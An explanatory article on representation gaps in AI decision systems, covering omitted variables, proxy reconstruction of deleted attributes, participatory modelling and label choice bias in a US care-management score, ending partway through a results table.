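# Representation gaps in AI systems: what a model can and cannot take into account

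## What a representation gap is and where it arises

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that makes or informs decisions works from a description of the world, such as a patient's file, a feed of posts or a stack of job applications. Such descriptions always leave things out. A representation gap is something that matters to the outcome or the decision but that the system cannot, or does not tend to, take into account. For example, a hospital's model may estimate which patients will miss a follow-up visit without any information on whether they can get to the clinic. A hiring model may score two applications from one person as if they came from two people. Gaps are easy to overlook because the system still returns an answer for every case, with no sign that a fact is missing.

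### How developers build a system

The hospital's staff keep records, for example with one row per patient. The developers choose some columns as inputs, such as age, diagnosis and past visits, and one as the target, here whether the patient missed the follow-up. Past cases with both inputs and a recorded target serve as training examples. The developers also choose an objective, the quantity that training should raise or lower, which is usually some average of the model's errors on those examples. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve the objective. The trained model then turns a new patient's inputs into an output, in this case a probability. Somebody still has to decide what to do with the output, often by setting a threshold. For example, staff might phone every patient whose risk exceeds 40%.

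*Classification*, a chapter of the 2023 textbook on fairness in machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, writes X for the inputs and Y for the target and represents a population as a probability distribution over pairs of X and Y. This step already leaves out how people change and affect one another, because it reduces them to a fixed table with a weight for each row. It also assumes that acting on a prediction does not change the outcome, which is false when a school helps students its model marks as likely to drop out.

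A chatbot goes through the same stages with different material. The records are text, the input is the passage so far, the target is the next fragment of text, and the objective favours models that assign that fragment a high probability. Developers then usually train the model further on people's judgements of its answers. These raters can only favour answers they are shown, and Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ontologies in Design* that they typically choose among a limited set.

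### When a missing fact matters

Write the outcome as

Y = f(X, U) + noise

where X stands for the facts in the inputs, U for relevant facts outside them, f for the true relationship, and noise for whatever would stay unpredictable (and average out to zero) even for someone who had both X and U. The model has only X. If squared error is the yardstick, the best possible prediction is r(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among all the people whose records read x. More data of the same kind bring a model closer to r(x) and never past it. The error that remains has two parts:

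E[(Y − r(X))²] = E[Var(f(X, U) | X)] + Var(noise)

The first part is the cost of not having U. It measures how much the expected outcome varies among people whose records are identical.

Suppose that half of the patients with the same record own a car and miss the follow-up 10% of the time, while the other half have no transport and miss it 50% of the time. The model predicts a 30% risk for all of them. If the hospital phones patients only when their predicted risk is above 40%, it phones none of them, although it would have phoned the half without transport had it known about their situation. In the formula, the missing fact accounts for 0.04 of a total squared error of 0.21, less than a fifth, but its absence leads to the wrong decision for half of the patients.

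The score would also pass a standard check for calibration, which means that 30% of patients with a score of 30% miss the visit. *Classification* shows that the best possible score is calibrated for any group that the inputs can define. The inputs cannot define the group of patients without transport, so the check cannot identify them.

Many omissions do no harm. The outcome may not depend on U, as with a patient's eye colour, or X may already determine U. U may also affect the outcome without changing what anyone does. At a threshold of 5%, for example, the hospital phones both halves anyway. This last case depends on how the system is used, so the same omission can be harmless in one system and serious in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* gives an example from drug software. A program that warns of dangerous drug interactions may need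 few concepts from chemistry, and one that helps chemists synthesise drugs may need no concept of an interaction. Leaving out those concepts does not give either program a gap. Anyone who claims that a system has a gap has to name the outcome or decision that the missing fact would change.

### Where gaps arise

In computer science, a system's ontology is the set of things it can distinguish. It consists of entities (the units the system treats as separate, such as patients or posts), their attributes, and the relationships between them. The first three rows of the table cover these three parts, and the remaining rows cover the stages from the system's data to its output.

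| Place | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Unit of record | A streaming service keeps one profile per household, so a parent and a child count as one viewer. |
| Attributes | A loan form has a box for income and none for the elderly mother whom the applicant supports. |
| Links between records | A school holds files on two brothers with nothing to connect them. |
| Outcomes observed | A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. |
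| Target | A health programme predicts the cost of care where it means medical need. |
| Objective | A route planner minimises minutes, and a quiet street counts for nothing. |
| What the trained model learned | Every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and the model learns to detect grass. |
| Default output | A chatbot that Haghighi and colleagues asked for a picture of a tree drew one without roots. |

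The definition includes the words "no tendency" to cover the last three rows. The route planner's map may well include noise levels, and the photographs do contain cows, so better records would not help in either case.

The unit of record and the links are hard to distinguish in practice. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents in industry, describes one physical sensor listed under three identifiers in a company's systems. Without an ontology that connects the identifiers, the agent treats them as three independent data streams, so one faulty reading could look like three that agree. Adding attributes to each stream would not fix this, because the agent would still lack the fact that all three refer to the same sensor.

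### What does not count as a gap

Suppose a social media company's ranking formula contains both the time people spend on a post and the number of users who report it as abusive, and gives time spent ten times the weight of reports. A critic who thinks these weights are wrong is making a value judgement about things the system does represent. If users have no way to report abuse, or the formula has no term for reports, the system has a representation gap. Omitting reports has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero, so a company that omits them on purpose has both made a value judgement and created a gap.

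Haghighi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between values and ontologies, meaning what people allow themselves to think or talk about. In AI therapy, analyzing values may reveal identities that a system ignores or censors, while analyzing its ontology may reveal, for instance, that the possibility of healing as a community rather than one patient at a time never came up.

Unlike a gap, random error cancels out when averaged over many similar people. In the example, the hospital model's prediction is 20 percentage points too low for every patient without transport and 20 points too high for every car owner, and averaging within either group does not remove the error. A shortage of examples causes a different kind of error. The number of possible combinations of inputs grows exponentially with the number of columns, so a finite set of records will miss many of them. More records of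 the same kind reduce these errors but do not reduce a gap. The boundary between U and noise is not sharp, because it depends on what people have thought of measuring, and missed appointments look random until somebody asks about cars.

Unequal treatment and representation gaps overlap, but either can occur without the other. A gap may burden everyone equally. And when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates for the two, as *Classification* explains. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which covers chest, skin and retina images, reports that the race and gender differences occur at the decision threshold that all groups share. Unequal error rates are a good reason to look for a gap, but they don't establish that one exists.

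### Why deleting a column does not delete the information

To avoid discrimination, organisations often remove gender or ethnicity from a model's inputs, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025), summarising earlier work, notes that this is generally not enough because other variables can encode group membership.

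If a feature is normally distributed in two groups of equal size, and its average differs between them by a fifth of a standard deviation, a guess at someone's group from this feature alone is right 54% of the time. With n such features, all independent, the accuracy is Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 69% for 25 features, 84% for 100 and 98% for 400. Real features overlap with one another, so accuracy rises more slowly, but a browsing history contains a great many of them. *Classification* mentions visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. If developers delete a gender column that a model used and then retrain it, the new model will tend to reconstruct gender from the other columns and may compute essentially the same function as the old one.

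To test language models in hiring, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested inferred ethnicity with F1 scores (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) between 0.925 and 0.997, and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980. Gemini 3 Flash inferred ethnicity almost entirely from languages. Its score was 0.972 with every marker present and fell to 0.130 once languages were also removed. The 18 models in the study also favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical. The study deliberately used stereotypical markers, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

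In Germany, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (*Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, 2026) looked for subtler traces. They combined 30 real job profiles with 40 names and had language models write a résumé for each pair. Then they removed the personal details, replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones, and trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. The classifier could still reliably tell résumés written for male names from those written for female names by which neutral synonyms the models had used. Traces of ethnicity were only weak, so deleted attributes may not all remain equally detectable.

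Sometimes a model's input carries a fact that no column records. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a patient's type of insurance, a proxy for social and economic position, from X-rays that showed no disease. They report AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.68 on two large datasets. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. Age, race and sex were unlikely to explain the signal.

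A system's list of columns is therefore a poor guide to its gaps. In the formula, deleting a column moves a variable from X to U, but if the remaining inputs nearly determine that variable, the loss from not having it stays close to zero. However, the fact that a model can recover insurance status from an X-ray does not show that a diagnostic model uses that information. Tan and colleagues tested for use separately, by comparing hiring outcomes.

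### Ontology and the study of classification

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, and attempts to sort the world into categories go back to Aristotle. According to the computer scientist Tom Gruber's *Ontology (Definition)* (2009), AI researchers had borrowed the word by the 1980s for theories of a modelled world and for a component of knowledge-based software. Gruber's *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (1993) gives the standard definition of an ontology as an explicit specification of a conceptualisation, where a conceptualisation is a simplified view of the world for some purpose. Gruber added: "For AI systems, what 'exists' is that which can be represented."

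In Gruber's worked example, a first draft defines a physical quantity as a number together with one of seven units: metre, second, kilogram, ampere, kelvin, mole or candela. Under this definition, three feet is not a quantity. Gruber criticises the draft and makes the unit of measure a class of its own, to which others can add new units. He still holds that an ontology should make as few claims about the world as its purpose allows.

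In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied categories that officials and professions apply to people, including lists of diseases and the racial classes of apartheid South Africa. They argue that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They call this inescapable and not inherently bad, but dangerous. For example, standardised school tests show some skills and hide others. Adding a category is not always a clear gain either. When the US government moved in 1997 to let people choose more than one race on official forms, people who identified as multiracial marched in favour, but many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the option because they expected it to blur distinctions that policy relied on.

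A trained neural network comes with no text that an inspector could read, such as a census form or one of Gruber's definitions. Shakeri (2026) argues in *The Metaphysics We Train* that a network's view of the world emerges from training without anybody having stated or debated it. Part of that view comes from the network's design, through its inductive bias, the kind of function a learning system tends to settle on when it has little data. By Gruber's criterion, a program is committed to an ontology when nothing it visibly does conflicts with the ontology's definitions. Applying this criterion to a trained network means changing a fact in the input and seeing whether the output changes with it.

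## Listing what the system records and what the people affected say matters

To change a fact in a system's input and observe the effect on the output, an investigator has to know which facts the input contains. The investigator therefore starts by listing what the system can distinguish and do, then makes a second list of what the people it affects say matters to the outcome. Anything on the second list with no counterpart on the first may be a representation gap.

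### What goes on the system's list

The first list has six entries: the unit of record, its attributes, the links between records, the target, the objective, and the actions that can follow from an output. The table fills them in for three systems: a feed ranker, which orders the posts a social media user sees; a hiring screen, which sorts job applications before a recruiter reads them; and a care-management risk score, which picks patients for a programme of extra medical help. The target in the care column comes from an American system discussed in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020). The other entries show typical designs, not any particular company's.

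| | Feed ranker | Hiring screen | Care-management risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One post offered to one user | One application | One patient's insurance records for a year |
| Attributes | Topic, format and age of the post; the user's past clicks | Qualifications, skills, years in each job | Age, diagnoses, prescriptions, past costs |
| Links | Who follows whom | Application to vacancy | Patient to doctor |
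| Target | Whether the user clicks, comments or keeps watching | Whether a recruiter invited the applicant to interview | Cost of care in the coming year |
| Objective | The largest weighted total of predicted reactions | The fewest wrong predictions on past applications | The smallest average error in predicted cost |
| Actions | Show the post higher, lower or not at all | Pass the application on or reject it | Offer a place on the programme or not |

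The list should include the available actions because they limit which missing facts can matter. If a care programme can only offer advice on diet, learning that a patient has no way of getting to the clinic changes nothing. If the programme also has a budget for taxis, it can use that fact to decide who should get one. A short list of actions can therefore hide a gap, and asking staff what they would do if they knew more can help reveal it.

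Much of the first list, what the system records, can come from documents. Developers describe datasets in datasheets and models in model cards, which are standard forms covering such things as intended use and performance. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the algorithms they run, and Britain has a disclosure template for public bodies that covers purpose, data, oversight and impact (Mushkani, 2026, *Voices in the Loop*). The weakness of datasheets and model cards, according to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022), is that they largely represent the developers' perspective. This does little harm to the first list, because developers know what the columns are and a handful of raw records will show whether anybody fills them in. It is a serious defect for the second list, what the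 people affected say matters, because a datasheet won't list a column that nobody thought to include.

### Where the system ends

Whoever lists what the system records also decides where the system ends and its surroundings begin, a line computer scientists call the abstraction boundary. Designers describe what lies inside it and ignore the rest. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares three places to draw it. In the narrowest, the algorithmic frame, developers take the inputs and labels as given and evaluate only how accurately the model connects them. The data frame also covers the choice of inputs and labels, which lets developers compare, say, error rates by race. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that use the output.

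Selbst and colleagues use bail as their main example. A risk score estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date, and its developers may promise that racial disparity stays below some percentage at the recommended thresholds. But a judge decides whether to release the defendant. If judges follow the score in some cases and overrule it in others, different thresholds apply in practice and the disparity may exceed the promised limit. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to account for judges' decisions the framing trap.

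They describe four more traps. A tool that suits one employer or court may fail at the next, where people have different concerns about fairness (the portability trap). A formula for fairness covers only outcomes and leaves out procedure, yet firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal (the formalism trap). A new tool also changes how the people around it behave (the ripple effect trap). In sentencing, for example, a dangerousness score quantifies one purpose of punishment, and rehabilitation or deterrence may then count for less. Finally, a team that starts from a technology never asks whether it should build one (the solutionism trap).

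The boundary can't include a whole society, but Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one social element alongside the technical one. For the table, that would mean adding a row for whoever acts on the output. In the hiring column, the row would show that everyone the screen passes gets an interview. A wrong rejection is final, while wrongly passing an applicant takes only a little of the employer's time.

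Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, treat society as a complex adaptive system, one with many parts that keep adjusting to one another. They sort its contents into agents, precepts and artifacts. Agents are anything that can process information and act, including patients, doctors, insurers and the model itself. Precepts are the internal rules and beliefs that drive agents: the needs and problems they perceive, their theories of cause and effect, and their goals. Artifacts are the results of agents' behaviour, such as bills, buildings, laws and datasets. People's precepts shape what they do and so what artifacts they produce, and those artifacts in turn influence precepts.

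The scheme is loose (an organisation can be both an agent and an artifact), but it helps to explain why reading the records more closely has limits. Records are artifacts. A patient's reason for missing an appointment, perhaps that the last doctor did not listen, is a precept, and the file shows only that the appointment was missed. Developers have precepts too. They chose cost as the target in the care column because they believed that people with more complex needs would have spent more on care in the past, whatever their background, but the data do not record it. Martin and colleagues point out that the belief was false for African American patients, who had poorer access to care and so spent less.

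### Community-based system dynamics

Finding out about precepts requires asking people. Martin and colleagues propose community-based system dynamics, a way for a group to build a model of a problem together. It is based on system dynamics, a method for studying problems in which effects feed back into their causes. The engineer Jay Forrester developed that method in the 1950s to explain why inventories and orders in supply chains swung up and down, and found that managers were ignoring the effects of their own decisions. Critics said his later model of cities contained the modellers' assumptions and neglected those of people who had lived in cities. Modellers responded by building models in groups. Other versions of group modelling often only collect participants' answers about a problem that outsiders have defined, but the community-based version also teaches participants to use the tools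 themselves.

The first step is to choose who takes part. The group should include those who pay for the product, build it and use it, as well as people who have no contact with it but are affected by its results, such as the family of someone under arrest. No member has to understand the whole system. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a related procedure for hiring in which each participant contributes only their own view of their part in the decision.

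The group then graphs the problem over time, showing the trend so far, the future they want and the future they fear. Modellers call this graph the reference mode. It determines what the rest of the model is about, so an omission here does the most damage. A hospital might graph the cost per patient, while patients might graph the number of days they were well enough to work. Martin and colleagues warn against choosing a quantity just because data on it already exist.

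Participants next draw a causal loop diagram, writing down quantities and joining them with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two quantities move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. If the arrows form a loop, the group multiplies their signs. A positive product means the loop is reinforcing and amplifies any change, while a negative product means it is balancing and dampens change.

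In one loop for the care-management score, a patient visits the doctor less often, so the recorded cost of their care falls. The lower cost gives them lower priority for the programme, so they get less help with appointments, transport and medicines, and then visit even less often. All four arrows have a plus sign, so the loop is reinforcing.

For example, two patients might be equally ill, but one sees a doctor eight times a year and the other, who has no car, goes four times. Each visit costs $500, and the programme accepts anyone whose care cost more than $3,000 in the previous year. If a place on the programme adds one visit a year and being left out removes one, then after two years the first patient makes ten visits a year and the second makes two. A model could correctly predict both patients' costs every year while the difference between them grew from $2,000 to $4,000, even though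 the patients were still equally ill.

A patient in the room might object that people who skip the doctor end up in the emergency department, which is expensive. That adds a second loop, in which fewer visits lead to more emergencies (a minus sign), and more emergencies lead to higher recorded cost, higher priority, more help and more visits. This loop is balancing because it has one minus sign. The patient without a car may therefore reach the programme, but only after an emergency.

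Two short strokes on an arrow mark a delay. In the example, last year's bills set this year's priority, so an evaluation six months after enrolment would miss how the help affects later priority.

To simulate a diagram, the group has to turn it into stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a bath, and flows fill or drain it:

S(t) = S(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (inflow − outflow) du

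Untreated illness is a stock that new complaints add to and treatment drains, so a patient who returns after three years away brings three years' worth. A yearly count of visits does not show this accumulation. Modellers draw a cloud where a flow crosses the edge of the model, meaning that whatever enters it stops affecting the system. Practitioners encourage one another to challenge the clouds. For example, patients who lose their insurance might disappear into one, and somebody could ask whether they really stop affecting the hospital. Drawing the abstraction boundary on paper lets a group point to it and argue about it.

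Martin and colleagues illustrate the last step, simulation, with an invented lender that considers either halving the credit score it requires or giving people with low scores longer to repay. Over 20 simulated years, with the change in year ten, both policies raise profit by almost the same amount. The simulated borrowers fall into two groups, who repay with probability 0.8 and 0.6. The groups' average credit scores drift apart under the lower requirement, but both rise under longer terms, especially the second group's. The comparison is a good case for looking beyond profit, but a weaker one against the lower requirement than the paper suggests, because the scores follow almost the same curves with no policy change, so the gap was widening anyway. These results also come from the modellers' equations, not from data on real borrowers. *Operational Research* (2023) gives a useful minimum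 standard, which is that the model should reproduce the problem by itself. If a group's loops cannot generate the trend it drew at the start, something is still missing from the model.

### How loop diagrams differ from ordinary causal graphs

Most causal graphs in machine learning are directed acyclic graphs, in which no path of arrows returns to its start. An analyst can use such a graph to work out which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect from data. An analyst cannot do this with a loop diagram, which its makers regard as informal and incomplete. But a loop diagram shows feedback and delay directly, and it can include things nobody has measured. Leaving out unmeasured things means assuming they have no effect, which Martin and colleagues consider probably the worst assumption of all.

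The difference is partly convenience. An analyst can unroll the care loop into an acyclic graph by giving each variable a node for each year, so that visits in one year affect priority the next year and visits the year after. But the graph grows with each year added, and few groups would want to draw it on a whiteboard.

Sethi, Martin and Klu (2025) report in *SYMBIOSIS* that the notation used in loop diagrams often takes extensive training. They built an assistant on Google's Gemini model that translates the diagrams into plain language and back. Participants still have to check its drafts, since a language model may add causal assumptions that nobody in the group holds.

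### Deciding which differences to pursue

A good session can produce far more missing items than any team could add. Four questions help to sort them.

Each item on the list should have a plausible causal path to the outcome that matters, not just a correlation with whatever the database happens to contain. To identify that outcome, Coston and colleagues suggest imagining an oracle that could answer anything about the future, and writing down what one would ask it. For a hotline that screens reports of child abuse, the question might be whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records instead contain information such as whether anyone reports the family again, and a hostile neighbour can raise the number of reports without any change in the harm to the child.

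An item can wait if it changes no decisions because everybody stays on the same side of the threshold, as with the hospital's phone calls to patients.

A system may leave out a factor that matters to the people affected because there are no reliable data on it. In Pittsburgh, the charity 412 Food Rescue passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped to design an algorithm that suggests where each donation should go. Participants named how fast an organisation could hand out food as an important factor. The researchers kept the factors that came up most often and had reliable data, and speed is not among the eight they used. The omission may well have mattered, because Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for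 fairer food distribution*, a practitioner account, reports that leftovers often go to waste when an organisation accepts more than it needs. When there are no usable data on a factor, one option is to leave the final choice to a person who knows about it, as the Pittsburgh system did.

Being on record can harm people in several ways, so some information may be better left out. The same researchers left out the type and address of each recipient organisation because these could hint at its clients' race, gender or age and invite biased answers. Martin and colleagues add that a precise model of a community's weak points could help somebody exploit them.

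The answers to these questions differ across the three systems in the table. Job applicants might want the hiring screen to record that they took a two-year break to care for a parent. That could change how a recruiter interprets the break, and a form could ask about it, but some applicants would rather not tell an employer about their families. Social media users might say that they regret half of what they watch. A short survey could record this with little risk to anyone, but the ranking formula would also need a term for regret. Members of a support group might want the feed to treat the group as a unit, which would require more than adding a column to the data. For the care score, transport passes all four tests once the programme can pay for a taxi.

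### Evidence that participation improves a system

The evidence is thin. Two projects offer numbers.

Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants over a year. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, and the researchers fitted a linear model to the answers. Fifteen participants stayed to the end and could choose between this model and a set of rules they had written themselves. For every donation, each person's model ranks all possible recipients and gives them points by rank, which the program adds up. The researchers ran the program on 1,760 past donations and compared the results with the decisions of human dispatchers. The Gini index, on which 0 means that every organisation receives the same and 100 means that one receives everything, was 42 for the program and 68 for the dispatchers. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations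 under the program and 5% under the dispatchers. The program's typical donation went to a poorer neighbourhood, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% against 18.3%, and the researchers found no loss of efficiency.

These improvements are sizeable, but it is unclear how much of them is due to participation. The study compared the program with busy people who often chose for convenience, and it did not test an algorithm designed by developers alone. Picking recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, more equal than either the program or the people. Random choice would not have favoured poor neighbourhoods, so the weight that participants gave to need probably helped those neighbourhoods, though a developer might have thought of poverty too. A smaller finding is the clearest sign that asking people helps. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the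 volunteers' own models showed that many did not.

The other project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, has a better comparison. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They trained one model on the resulting list and another on the list Anthropic had written for its own models, and kept everything else the same. The two lists shared only about half of their concepts. For example, the public's list included a rule favoring answers that suit people with disabilities, while the company's list had no specific focus on accessibility. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large drop for disability. The two models did about equally well in language, mathematics and helpfulness, and raters slightly preferred the company's model on harmlessness.

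This is close to the result an investigator would hope for, in which people name a missing item, developers add it, and behaviour improves in that area. However, Huang and colleagues did not test the accessibility rule separately from the rest of the list, and a test of stereotypes cannot show whether disabled users find the answers easier to use.

Beyond these two, most of the literature describes processes. Mushkani's atlas of 131 participatory AI projects records who took part and at what stage, but not whether the systems improved. Participants helped to formulate the problem in 85 projects, to train a model in 16 and to develop one in 9. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that frontline users can reveal risks that developers miss, but finds most participatory efforts limited in scope. Martin and colleagues list uses of community-based system dynamics in maternal health,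 food supply, mental health and alcohol abuse. They argue, plausibly, that African American participants would probably have caught the mistake in the care-management score. But neither they nor Sethi and colleagues report a machine learning system that worked better because a community had modelled the problem first. A fair test would give several teams the same data, have half of them work with a community, and compare the systems on an outcome the community chose.

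### Objections and replies

The people who take part in a study may not resemble the people affected. In the Pittsburgh study, everyone was white except one Asian participant, and none of the people who eat the food took part. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them, partly because the charity had no contact details for clients. The researchers planned to recruit more widely next.

How much this matters depends on what the participants are asked to do. An unbalanced group that votes on weights will produce unbalanced weights, but a group looking for missing items needs only one member who knows about each item. If a share p of the affected people know about an item, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen participants does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an item known to 5% of people, 23 participants give a 69% chance and 60 give 95%. Volunteers are not a random sample, though,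 and an email invitation will not reach people without email, however many others reply. Inviting the people the system seems to serve worst is better than inviting more people.

Voting can also remove items that the search found. Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two groups by their opinions, multiplied the groups' rates of agreement with each statement, and kept statements that scored above about 0.72. A statement that 95% of one group and 70% of the other support scores 0.67 and is dropped. The method keeps a large minority from being outvoted, but it doesn't protect people who are too few to form an opinion group. An investigator compiling a list of omissions should keep unpopular items until somebody has checked them.

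Critics also complain that organisations consult people and then do as they had planned, which they call participation-washing. *ONION* (2025) relays a distinction between participation as work, as consultation without decision-making power, and as justice, and notes that the field lacks clear standards for judging any of these. *The Right to AI* (2025) reviews nine projects, including the two above, and regards it as contested whether participation shifts power at all. *Power to the People?* (2022) asks for more clarity about whom participation is supposed to serve. Mushkani proposes a minimum record of who took part, at what stage, which decisions they could influence, and how their input reached those decisions. For the two lists, this could be as simple as a column in which the developers write what they did about each item and why. Such a record does not give participants any power,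 but it makes it harder to ignore them without anyone noticing.

The most awkward objection is that the developers who run the process can repeat their own omissions. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 example statements to get people started, seven of them inspired by the company's list. They also removed proposals that their training method could not carry out, such as a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity. The Pittsburgh team dropped factors without reliable data. These choices were reasonable, but they kept the second list closer to the first. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) notes that affected people's ideas of fairness frequently differ from experts' practice, and that experts may get those ideas wrong when they translate them into measurable criteria.

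One remedy is to let the people concerned design the records from the beginning. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) comes from a project that had spent five years working with activists who document feminicide, the killing of women because they are women. Together they developed two AI tools that filter news reports and help to record cases. One of the researchers had monitored such killings in Uruguay for over ten years. Few companies will wait that long, but a quicker precaution is to ask the people affected what matters before showing them what the system records, so that they describe their own situation and not the developers' columns. Their list will also have omissions because, as Martin and colleagues say, nobody's theory of a problem is complete.

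## Checking whether the prediction target stands for the right thing

The prediction target, one entry on the system's list, needs its own check. It is often a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one people care about. The care-management score, for example, uses cost in place of medical need. If the proxy differs systematically from the real quantity, a model can predict the proxy perfectly and still rank people wrongly, a problem researchers call label choice bias. Ordinary accuracy tests cannot detect this bias because they compare the predictions with the same faulty label.

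### Comparing a proxy with the real quantity

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) carried out the best-known check for label choice bias in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which examined a care-management score used across the United States. Two of them later helped turn the method into a guide for health organisations, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021).

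An investigator first finds out which recorded variable the model predicts, which staff may not know. In the playbook's worked case, a team leader says the tool predicts risk, and the investigator learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts a patient's costs over the next year.

The next step is to name the ideal target, the quantity that would best guide the decision. The ideal target depends on how staff use the score. For models that predict missed appointments, the playbook gives voluntary absences as the ideal target, because patients who face barriers to care miss visits too. A hospital that wants to offer taxis would instead look for the patients who would come if they could.

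The investigator then needs a measure of the ideal target that avoids whatever distorts the proxy. For medical need, this could be a blood test or a count of active chronic conditions. Both are imperfect because they depend on the patient seeing a clinician, so it is best to use several measures. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a similar practice, outcome cross-validation, which means training a model on one proxy and then testing it on others that experts consider reasonable. Agreement between the proxies is reassuring only if they don't share a flaw.

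Social media ranking systems predict clicks, but their makers hope to learn what people prefer. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) points out that people sometimes click mindlessly. A survey of what users regret watching would be a more independent measure of their preferences.

Finally, the investigator sorts people into narrow bands by score and compares the independent measure across groups within each band. With R for the score and H for the measure of health need, the test is whether

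E[H | R = r, group A] = E[H | R = r, group B]

If the two groups differ in health near the cut-off, members of one have to be sicker than members of the other to get the same help.

Suppose a year's care costs $2,000 per chronic condition for patients who live near a clinic, and $1,500 for patients who live far away and skip some visits. A model predicts these costs exactly, and a programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000. If a near patient and a far patient have four conditions each, their predicted costs are $8,000 and $6,000, so the programme accepts only the near patient. An auditor who compares predicted with actual costs will find a perfect match in both groups. The disparity appears if the auditor counts the conditions of patients with the same score. At $6,000, each near patient has three conditions and each far patient has four.

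Averages over whole groups can hide the difference. If the far patients had four conditions on average and the near patients three, both groups would cost $6,000 on average and the model would look fair. The comparison also depends on choosing the right groups. If the auditor had compared men with women, and both lived equally close to the clinic, the auditor would have missed the problem.

Checking whether patients with equal scores have equal need is a sensible test when a programme has limited places. Emergency departments have a different problem, because a quick first look at a patient takes little time, while missing a critical condition can cause serious harm. For a hospital partner, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues therefore measured how often triage missed critical conditions, using a list of those that doctors and nurses would not want to miss. The standard triage index, which relies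 partly on how many resources a patient will probably use, was much better at catching these conditions in white patients than in Black patients.

### What the care-management study found

The care-management programme offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such risk scores to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records, a combination outside researchers rarely get for commercial software. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and for those between the 55th and 97th, their own doctor decided. The model used the previous year's insurance claims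 but not race.

The score predicted actual spending in the following year well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But it was a poor measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

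The reason was that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Their costs were lower for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Skipped care therefore seems to have raised later bills, but not by enough to close the difference. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination. They did not measure how much each contributed.

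Comparing group averages would not have revealed any of this. Black patients had a slightly higher average score than white patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). Their average costs were only 12% higher ($8,442 against $7,540), although they had 58% more chronic conditions.

The researchers ran a simulation to see how the disparity affected places on the programme. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure measures the size of the disparity and is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict.

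Doctors could have corrected the score but mostly did not. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

### Trying other labels

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

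| Target in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
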